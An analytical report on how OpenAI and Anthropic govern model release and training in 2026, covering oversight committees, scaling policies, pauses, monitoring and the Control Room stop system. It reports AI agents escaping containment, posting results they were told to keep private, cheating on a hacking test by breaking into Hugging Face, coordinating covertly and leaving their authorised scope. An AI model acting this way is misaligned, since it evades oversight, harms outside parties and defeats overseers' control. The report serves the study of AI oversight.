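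OpenAI (2026) published its second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. The newer document has a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI thinks monitoring after launch may address this better than testing before launch.

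Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that scrutinises OpenAI's charitable duties, calls the Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework because, it says, the newer rules omit the duty to halt development at the Critical level and make outside evaluation optional. These changes matter because OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the newer rules. The group is right about the duty to halt. The difference on outside evaluation is smaller than the group suggests, since the Preparedness Framework promises it only when OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and finds it feasible. The newer rules are also stricter in one respect, because they set a lower bar for harm.

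### What two attorneys general added

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit later controlled a company that could raise money from investors. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after negotiating conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and secured concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety.

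Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. The most important for releases is that the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The agreements also give the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversight of how the corporation develops and deploys models. The committee can halt a release or require the corporation to reduce a risk.

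The duty to consider only the mission could greatly change a decision. In the earlier invented example, a company with an announced launch date expected to lose 8 from a delay and 100 from a serious fault, so it delayed only if the chance of a fault was above 8%. Suppose 5 of the 8 was profit for shareholders. A director who considers only the mission must leave that out, and should also count the further 300 of harm to people outside the company. The director would then delay if the chance of a fault was above 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%.

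But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director could argue that profits pay for safety research, or that a delay would help a more careless rival. If he puts the 5 back for those reasons, the threshold rises to 8 ÷ 400, or 2%. The duty rules out some reasons for hurrying, but a director can restate many of them as ways to serve the mission. An outsider who sees only the final vote can't tell whether he has done this.

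The chain of authority now looks like this:

| Who | What they can do about a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend a launch, more tests or better safeguards | The chief executive or his designee |
| Chief executive or designee | Decide whether to launch, and accept any remaining risk | The Safety and Security Committee or the board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Demand information, require safeguards, halt a release | The Foundation's board, which sets the committee's powers |
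| Foundation's board | Appoint and remove the corporation's directors | A court, if an attorney general or another party with standing sues |

In practice, the division of power is less clear. The Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, allows "the Board" to reverse a decision, but OpenAI now has two boards. According to Not For Private Gain, the company also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. Halting the launch of a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but announcing a launch date before the tests are finished might not, even though OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that such an announcement can affect safety just as much.

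### Two formal requests for delay

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that its questions and requests for data had caused a delay on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

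Kolter's court testimony about actual delays is better evidence of a working check than the public record of Google's council, which never met, or Microsoft's count of sensitive cases, which leaves out how they ended. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. A week's wait for a missing document and three months spent repairing a dangerous fault would each count as one request. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's leaders accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily tolerate.

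Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to supervise OpenAI properly. All its members are part-time. The Foundation has hired people for its grant-making, but the group found no public evidence that it employs anyone to help the committee oversee the corporation. The agreements oblige the corporation to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, so the committee could have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. Without such help, its members depend on the people they oversee to tell them what to worry about, much as Axon's ethics board did.

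In early September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and it had not yet named one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

In principle, the overlap should matter least for safety. The corporation's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, so those who sit on both boards have the same duty on each. The conflict arises when directors decide whether something is a safety decision, because shareholders' interests count if it isn't. A director who has approved a revenue plan on one board may also be reluctant to stop the product that plan depends on when sitting on the other, whatever the agreements allow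 directors to consider.

The committee can't act on problems it doesn't hear about. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, after earlier signs that they were getting out. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about those signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

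### Astra reaches a level with no written safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt the model's development until it had specified them. The company expected to update the framework before that happened.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On 18 August, OpenAI said that some of Astra's training and test runs met its new security requirements, but that a significant number remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

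OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, the company began releasing the model to selected organisations as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities.

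Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. The company described new security measures in August, before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and required them for its work on the model. A defender of the company could argue this satisfied the duty to halt until safeguards existed, since the framework doesn't say where OpenAI must write them down. But the company had also expected to update the framework first, and it didn't. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them, but acknowledges that the company has since recognised the problem.

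A safety standard constrains a company more if the company sets it before seeing the test results. Suppose a company decides in the spring that its safeguards must block 99% of attempted attacks. In the autumn the model is ready to launch, and the safeguards block 97%. The company has to delay the launch or openly lower its standard. If it had set no figure in the spring, 97% might look like a good result, and the people choosing the standard would already know which choice permits the launch.

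OpenAI could have settled in advance who would approve the safeguards for a Critical model and how strong the evidence for them would have to be, since neither decision required knowing how Astra would work. There is a reasonable argument for waiting to write the safeguards themselves, because nobody can write good safeguards for abilities that nobody has seen. OpenAI now says the attack on Hugging Face showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so safeguards written in 2025 might have relied too heavily on the sandbox.

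OpenAI has promised a new framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for safety cases in training. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published, more than a year and a half later, although OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year.

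OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and from there to outside customers. OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This is looser than the framework, under which the group assesses every covered deployment, but the difference may just be casual phrasing. A revised framework would show whether the group still has to assess every such deployment.

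### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The Safety Advisory Group relies on others for the test results it reads. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks, designed ways to contain them, and ran the hurried tests of GPT-4o in 2024. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added the company's denial.

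The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody seems to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper did not withdraw its article. OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

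The two accounts mostly agree on who does the work but disagree on whether to call those people a team. OpenAI's arrangement could improve the tests, since a biologist who works alongside other biologists may design better ones. John Montgomery made a similar case at Microsoft when he said more of the Ethics and Society team's work would happen inside product teams.

Constantin's main concern is that no single team now sees all the risks, which matters most for risks that span more than one field. OpenAI warns in the Preparedness Framework that a model that can hack and also work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. Separate leaders for biology and cybersecurity could each do excellent work and still miss such a combination. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are in a position to notice it, but both have many other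 things to read.

The reorganisation also looked worse because it came when OpenAI needed experienced people. The previous head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. In May, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to the framework. The next version should show whether that post still exists.

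### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, an agent with this fault might have permission to look for flaws in one server but also probe another.

That describes the kind of failure, but not the tests, how often the model failed them or what result would have been good enough. Under the Preparedness Framework, the failure would weaken the argument that a model is safe because it follows instructions. The Safety Advisory Group could then find the safeguards inadequate and recommend either against the launch or for a launch with much tighter limits on what the model could access.

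OpenAI later confirmed the decision in general terms, when in November it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back until it can meet its own safety requirements. This suggests a delay rather than a cancellation. Judging by the date of the report, the company made the decision at most five weeks before the planned release, and perhaps only days before.

OpenAI had therefore already spent much of the model's cost, and stopping the release meant giving up or postponing the revenue. This is the clearest public case so far of OpenAI's tests stopping a whole release. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had planned to fall back on an older version if it found a problem, but it never needed to. In April 2025, it withdrew an update only after millions of people could use it.

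The delay was easier for OpenAI to accept because it had started selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a strong new product to offer. A fault in the next model would also have been unusually damaging so soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when regulators and journalists were watching the company closely. In the formula used for GPT-4o, *C* was fairly low and *H* was high. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model under those conditions. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a rival had just overtaken it and it had nothing else to sell.

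It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework it would have been Altman or someone he designated, unless the Safety and Security Committee stepped in. The shelving can't be one of Kolter's two formal requests, because he testified about those months earlier. The ordinary procedure worked if OpenAI's leaders held the model back on the advisory group's recommendation, but if the committee had to insist, the leaders had been willing to launch a model that did badly on safety tests, and only the committee, as the final check, stopped them.

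Outsiders can verify very little of this. When OpenAI launches a model, it normally publishes a system card, and customers and independent researchers can try the model. When it holds a model back, outsiders may have neither a card to read nor a model to try. Approved launches are therefore much easier to examine than stopped ones, although outsiders would learn more from the stopped ones about how strict OpenAI's review is.

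In November, OpenAI invited in embedded assessors from four outside organisations, but their access is narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An assessor might learn from those messages who objected to a launch and who overruled them. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

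California, which negotiated one of the 2025 agreements, says it has also had trouble getting information. In November the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and answered subpoenas mainly with already public material and some redacted messages. The state is suing under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, and has not proved these allegations in court. OpenAI says it has been open about the incident and will keep working with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major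 AI developer has found.

Some of the missing information could become public without a lawsuit, because the 2025 agreements require the corporation to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first is due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the Safety and Security Committee had delayed or halted a release.

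## Review before training and internal use: Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept a badly behaved model away from customers. But a release decision can't prevent harm before release, and in 2026 several models did damage while their developers were still testing them. Anthropic and OpenAI now do some of their safety review earlier, before a model trains further or before staff begin to use it. Anthropic started in 2023 with a written rule about when it would stop, and weakened that rule in February 2026. OpenAI mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, but by November 2026 it also required an approved safety case for much of its research.

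### Models that did harm before release

In one week of July 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents involving models that the public couldn't use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In the first, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI pulled the model back. In the second, an even more capable unreleased model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails cheated on a test of hacking ability by breaking into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the test's answers.

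Other developers found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's and Meta's models also broke into other companies during security tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed on a test flight and fallen on people who weren't passengers. A stricter launch procedure would have done little to prevent this damage, because it happened during testing.

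Staff can also misuse a model that only they can access. A malicious employee, or a thief who got into the company's systems, could use one of the testers' unrestricted versions to plan a cyberattack. A model that writes code for its own successor could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, so such a fault could spread widely. Transformer describes sabotage and insider attacks only as possibilities, unlike the break-ins, which have happened.

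The break-ins expose a weakness in any safety rule that depends on test results. Developers run hacking tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and several of these models did their damage during such tests. A rule that applies only after tests show a dangerous ability can't prevent harm done during the tests. A developer can avoid this problem by treating each new model as dangerous until the results are in, but it then has to pay for strong containment even when the model turns out to be harmless.

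### Anthropic's if-then rule

Anthropic had no written rule for safety review when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to keep testing the chatbot instead of releasing it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

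In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises if-then commitments: if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, then the company must take particular precautions. METR found that early policies of this kind covered training as well as release.

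Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, an idea it took from the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, explains the two levels that mattered most at the time. A model at level 2 may give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than a web search would. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Anthropic must then protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it can't do this immediately, it has to use a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing the launch.

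The policy affected a launch in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

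The rule seems to have helped here, because it gave the safety team a precise question to raise and set out in advance what would follow from the answer. But the delay was short and the answer suited Anthropic, so we can't tell from this episode what the company would have done if the tests had gone badly and the repairs had needed three months.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above Amodei. Anthropic's founders agreed to give the Trust, a group of experts, control of the board. Its members' financial benefit from the company's success would be limited, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists escalating high-risk cases to the board and the Trust as part of Anthropic's approach. This arrangement should make the people at the top more independent than most reviewers in this report. But telling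 the trustees about a case doesn't by itself give them a veto over it, and stopping a training run by replacing directors would be slow.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

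The argument for this condition is that a company that stops alone may achieve very little. If a less careful company is a month behind, the dangerous model still arrives a month later, with weaker safeguards. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

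If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, only a leader that was far ahead would ever have to pause. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a twelve-week lead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead. With a four-week lead, it would end up two weeks behind, so it would probably not have to pause. The rule is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Outsiders would also struggle to check who is ahead, since companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them.

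Karnofsky defends changing such rules. He compares early if-then commitments to the first version of a product, released rough and then improved. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open. A closer race might be one of the "new developments" that justify a revision. But this defence works better for a badly chosen threshold than for the pledge to pause. Such a pledge is easy to keep when nobody is close behind, so dropping it once rivals catch up removes most of its value.

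In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi raises a related objection. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Thezvi found no explanation of how the company would discover this, or why it would then stop. A fixed trigger would partly answer this, because the company would have written it down before it had a reason to ignore a problem. Thezvi also points out that a company can set a good example without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying there.

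### Six weeks and fourteen days

Although Anthropic had dropped the pledge nine months earlier, it delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, saying that no particular incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, it will extend the delay.

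Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and is building computing systems that better protect its model weights against theft, Scripps News reported. It is using the time to move more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei wrote that holding back models, commercially and inside the company, had led to "costly delays".

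Anthropic stopped unusually early, before starting the training run, so it had no partly trained model to lose. The main consequences are lost time and the need to use the chips for other work.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" by industry standards, but it is short compared with what he thinks safety research needs. In September he had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 20 weeks of a half-year would bring as much improvement as 40 weeks did before.

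The company also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. Entrepreneur describes this as an experiment. The wait is meant to stop AI from building its successors without people involved.

The better the new model is, the more a wait like this slows a company. If developing the next model would take 20 weeks with the old model's help, staff do a tenth of the work during the two-week wait. If the whole job would take 10 weeks with the new model, the remaining nine-tenths takes nine weeks, so the project lasts 11 weeks instead of 10. If the whole job would take only two weeks with the new model, the rest takes 1.8 weeks, so the project lasts 3.8 weeks, almost twice as long as without the wait.

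| Project length with the new model's help | Without a wait | With a 14-day wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as with the old model | 10 weeks | 11 weeks | 10% |
| Ten times as fast | 2 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 90% |

The wait therefore has little effect while AI is a useful assistant, but it would have a large effect if AI started to do most of the research, which is the situation that worries Amodei. However, a wait only gives reviewers time. To make it an approval gate, Anthropic would also have to name someone who can refuse approval on the fourteenth day, and decide what evidence would justify a refusal.

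### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from the company's disclosures and other published accounts:

- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks, which were supposed to have no contact, were exchanging messages on an improvised board. The team didn't understand the significance.
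- On 27 June, staff who were responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI then patched it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

About 700 agents took part in the attack the following weekend. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

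Not For Private Gain, which campaigns for tighter control of OpenAI, thinks these details strongly suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. The warning signs are easier to recognise now than they were at the time, and the team that saw the messages in May may have had dozens of other oddities to look into. The decision of 7 July is harder to excuse because staff had by then linked strange behaviour to the evaluation and the agents had brought down a server. OpenAI still repaired the damage and carried on within three days.

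One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That may help explain the decision, because people can learn to ignore incidents after a run of harmless ones. If 2% of odd incidents were the beginning of something serious, there would still be about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that the first 20 were all harmless, and staff could sincerely conclude that such incidents don't matter. A rule fixed in advance, such as stopping any test in which isolated agents communicate, isn't weakened by false alarms, but it would also have interrupted a lot of harmless tests.

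OpenAI did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning on these evaluations. It has since expanded its monitoring and tested it on a simulation of the incident. According to The Tribune, the new system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a system it built after learning what had gone wrong. Staff also had a warning on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, and let the evaluation continue, so a faster alert would not necessarily have led them to stop it.

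The recipients of the 27 June advice aren't public. Even if the advice had reached the Safety and Security Committee, the committee's power over releases would have been little use that week, because OpenAI was running a test and had no launch to halt.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the attack, OpenAI paused some work with its most advanced models that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 18 August it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company restarted that run on 28 August.

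The rule about Critical models in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains the pause in Astra's work. The attack on Hugging Face triggered no numbered threshold, but OpenAI stopped some of its other work because it judged that its containment had failed.

In September a model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. This time monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed training on 1 October.

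The company reacted far better in September than in June. It stopped work across the company over one model's contact with a chatbot, whereas in July it had resumed testing after a server crash. Even so, staff recognised the problem in under 20 minutes but took more than two hours to act on it.

OpenAI's answer is a system called Control Room, which it announced in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job needs an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so work stops instead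 of continuing unsupervised.

Control Room would fix part of September's problem. It would shorten the time between a decision to stop and the actual stop, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring software has made that decision. If most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding, OpenAI needs clearer instructions for its staff as much as a faster way to stop.

### A safety case before the run continues

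On 28 September, during the 11-day pause, OpenAI published its proposal for the industry to prepare safety documentation before further reinforcement learning. By November, six weeks later, the company required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case, according to Raj. Such jobs make up much of OpenAI's research.

The proposed guidelines cover how to train, contain and monitor the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should find and remove training tasks that a model can win by cheating, since a model that is rewarded for cheating will learn to do it. The software that scores a model's answers shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people would lose a useful way of spotting bad intentions.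 Developers should also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set in advance the level at which this blocks progress.

Some of the other guidelines seem to address the summer's mistakes directly. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. With such a monitor, the staff on 27 June would have had to decide whether to restart a stopped evaluation, and it is much easier to be cautious at that point.

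The idea of a safety case for training predates OpenAI's proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to older safety-critical industries, whose products are often more stable. An aircraft design changes little after its engineers make their safety case, whereas a model in training changes every day, so an argument that was sound when the run began may describe a weaker model than the one that exists a month later.

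OpenAI therefore has to keep checking during the run. *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the run. This means staff have to revisit the safety case during training, and its value depends on whether they stop the run when new evidence contradicts it.

The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model by employees or customers. The safety reviews in the three-stage process OpenAI published in November cover that use. OpenAI now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It has its strongest models attack the containment to find weaknesses, and it monitors all internal use that involves tools. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

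The review before internal use may be the most important of these. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it can't yet be sure how a model will behave. Once employees use the model for practical work, it has access to more systems, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's good behaviour. Reviewers must therefore use tests in a closed environment to predict how the model will act in a more open one.

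Those tests can help reviewers tell which of two models is safer, but they are less reliable for estimating how often either one will misbehave. Reviewers need that estimate to decide whether a particular model is safe enough. OpenAI studied models that often try to work out what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one might expect a model to behave best when it thinks someone is checking. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

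Anthropic postponed pretraining, while OpenAI's guidelines begin with reinforcement learning, after pretraining has used a great deal of computing power. Starting later makes some sense if the danger comes mostly from models that act, since reinforcement learning teaches them to act. But by then the company has an expensive, half-finished model that it will be reluctant to abandon.

### Fixed rules, judgement and competition

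The two companies have now stopped or delayed their own work several times, for very different reasons.

| Decision | What prompted it | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Amodei's worry about the consequences | At least three months | The company's judgement |
| Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A staff warning about biological weapons | Almost a week of tests | Test results below level 3 |
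| OpenAI pauses some training and Astra work, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks or more, depending on the work | Stricter security |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | A model's contact with an outside chatbot | 11 days | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No specific incident | At least six weeks | The company's satisfaction with its progress |

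Written rules clearly shaped only the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and part of the August pause. The longest delays, in 2022 and 2026, were matters of judgement. These cases include only occasions when companies stopped, so they don't show that rules are useless. A company that relies on judgement can also decide to continue, as OpenAI did on 27 June, and outsiders usually won't hear about that decision.

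Competition makes both approaches harder to sustain. Anthropic rewrote a rule when following it put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI, relying on judgement, accepted the disadvantage of its September pause without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company now cites that disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. A company will probably keep a rule that no one else follows only as long as it can withstand the disadvantage. Still, a company can drop an unwritten intention without anyone noticing, but it has to abandon a published rule in public, and Anthropic's change in February made the news.

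Judgement adapts better than rules do to surprises such as the failure of OpenAI's sandboxes in July. Karnofsky's argument for rough early rules is persuasive, since a company that waits until it understands every danger will write its rules too late. But OpenAI could have adapted faster. Its staff had two months of odd behaviour to learn from before the attack, and the company changed its procedures only afterwards.

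Outsiders can check a written rule much more easily than a judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, adapting principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nobody could have assessed the advice of 27 June this way, because it became public only after the attack. A written policy is also weaker evidence if the company has more than one, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's AI safety law, and thezvi takes this as a sign that the company will have one document for the law and use another "for real".

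A shared rule would also need a shared measurement. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. The company would use it to set thresholds that developers could cross only with adequate safeguards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can still monitor their models. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code, so others can't verify them. Anthropic's test for January is even harder to check, because it depends on whether the company is satisfied.

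A company can combine the two approaches by fixing in advance what will stop a run and leaving people to decide when it may start again. This takes little foresight, because the company has to identify only the signs of trouble, not the remedy. It also means that people who want to continue a run have to justify doing so. On 27 June, someone at OpenAI needed a good enough reason to stop the evaluation. If it had paused automatically, the people who wanted to restart it would have had to explain why agents that were supposed to have no contact were sending one another messages.

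## Deciding who gets access: Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

A company that has trained a dangerous model can give some people more access to it than others. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. All three companies first gave their model's strongest hacking abilities to people who defend computer systems, and later offered the public a more restricted version.

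### Defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies a preview of Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic worried the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company had 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

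Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, after the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The same month, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas, mainly hacking and biology. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on one set of scientific tasks, so the safeguards reduce performance only slightly on that kind of work.

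OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking and restricted specific abilities of the model. A handful of testers got full access. The restricted version went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version can review and repair code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows how to attack a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

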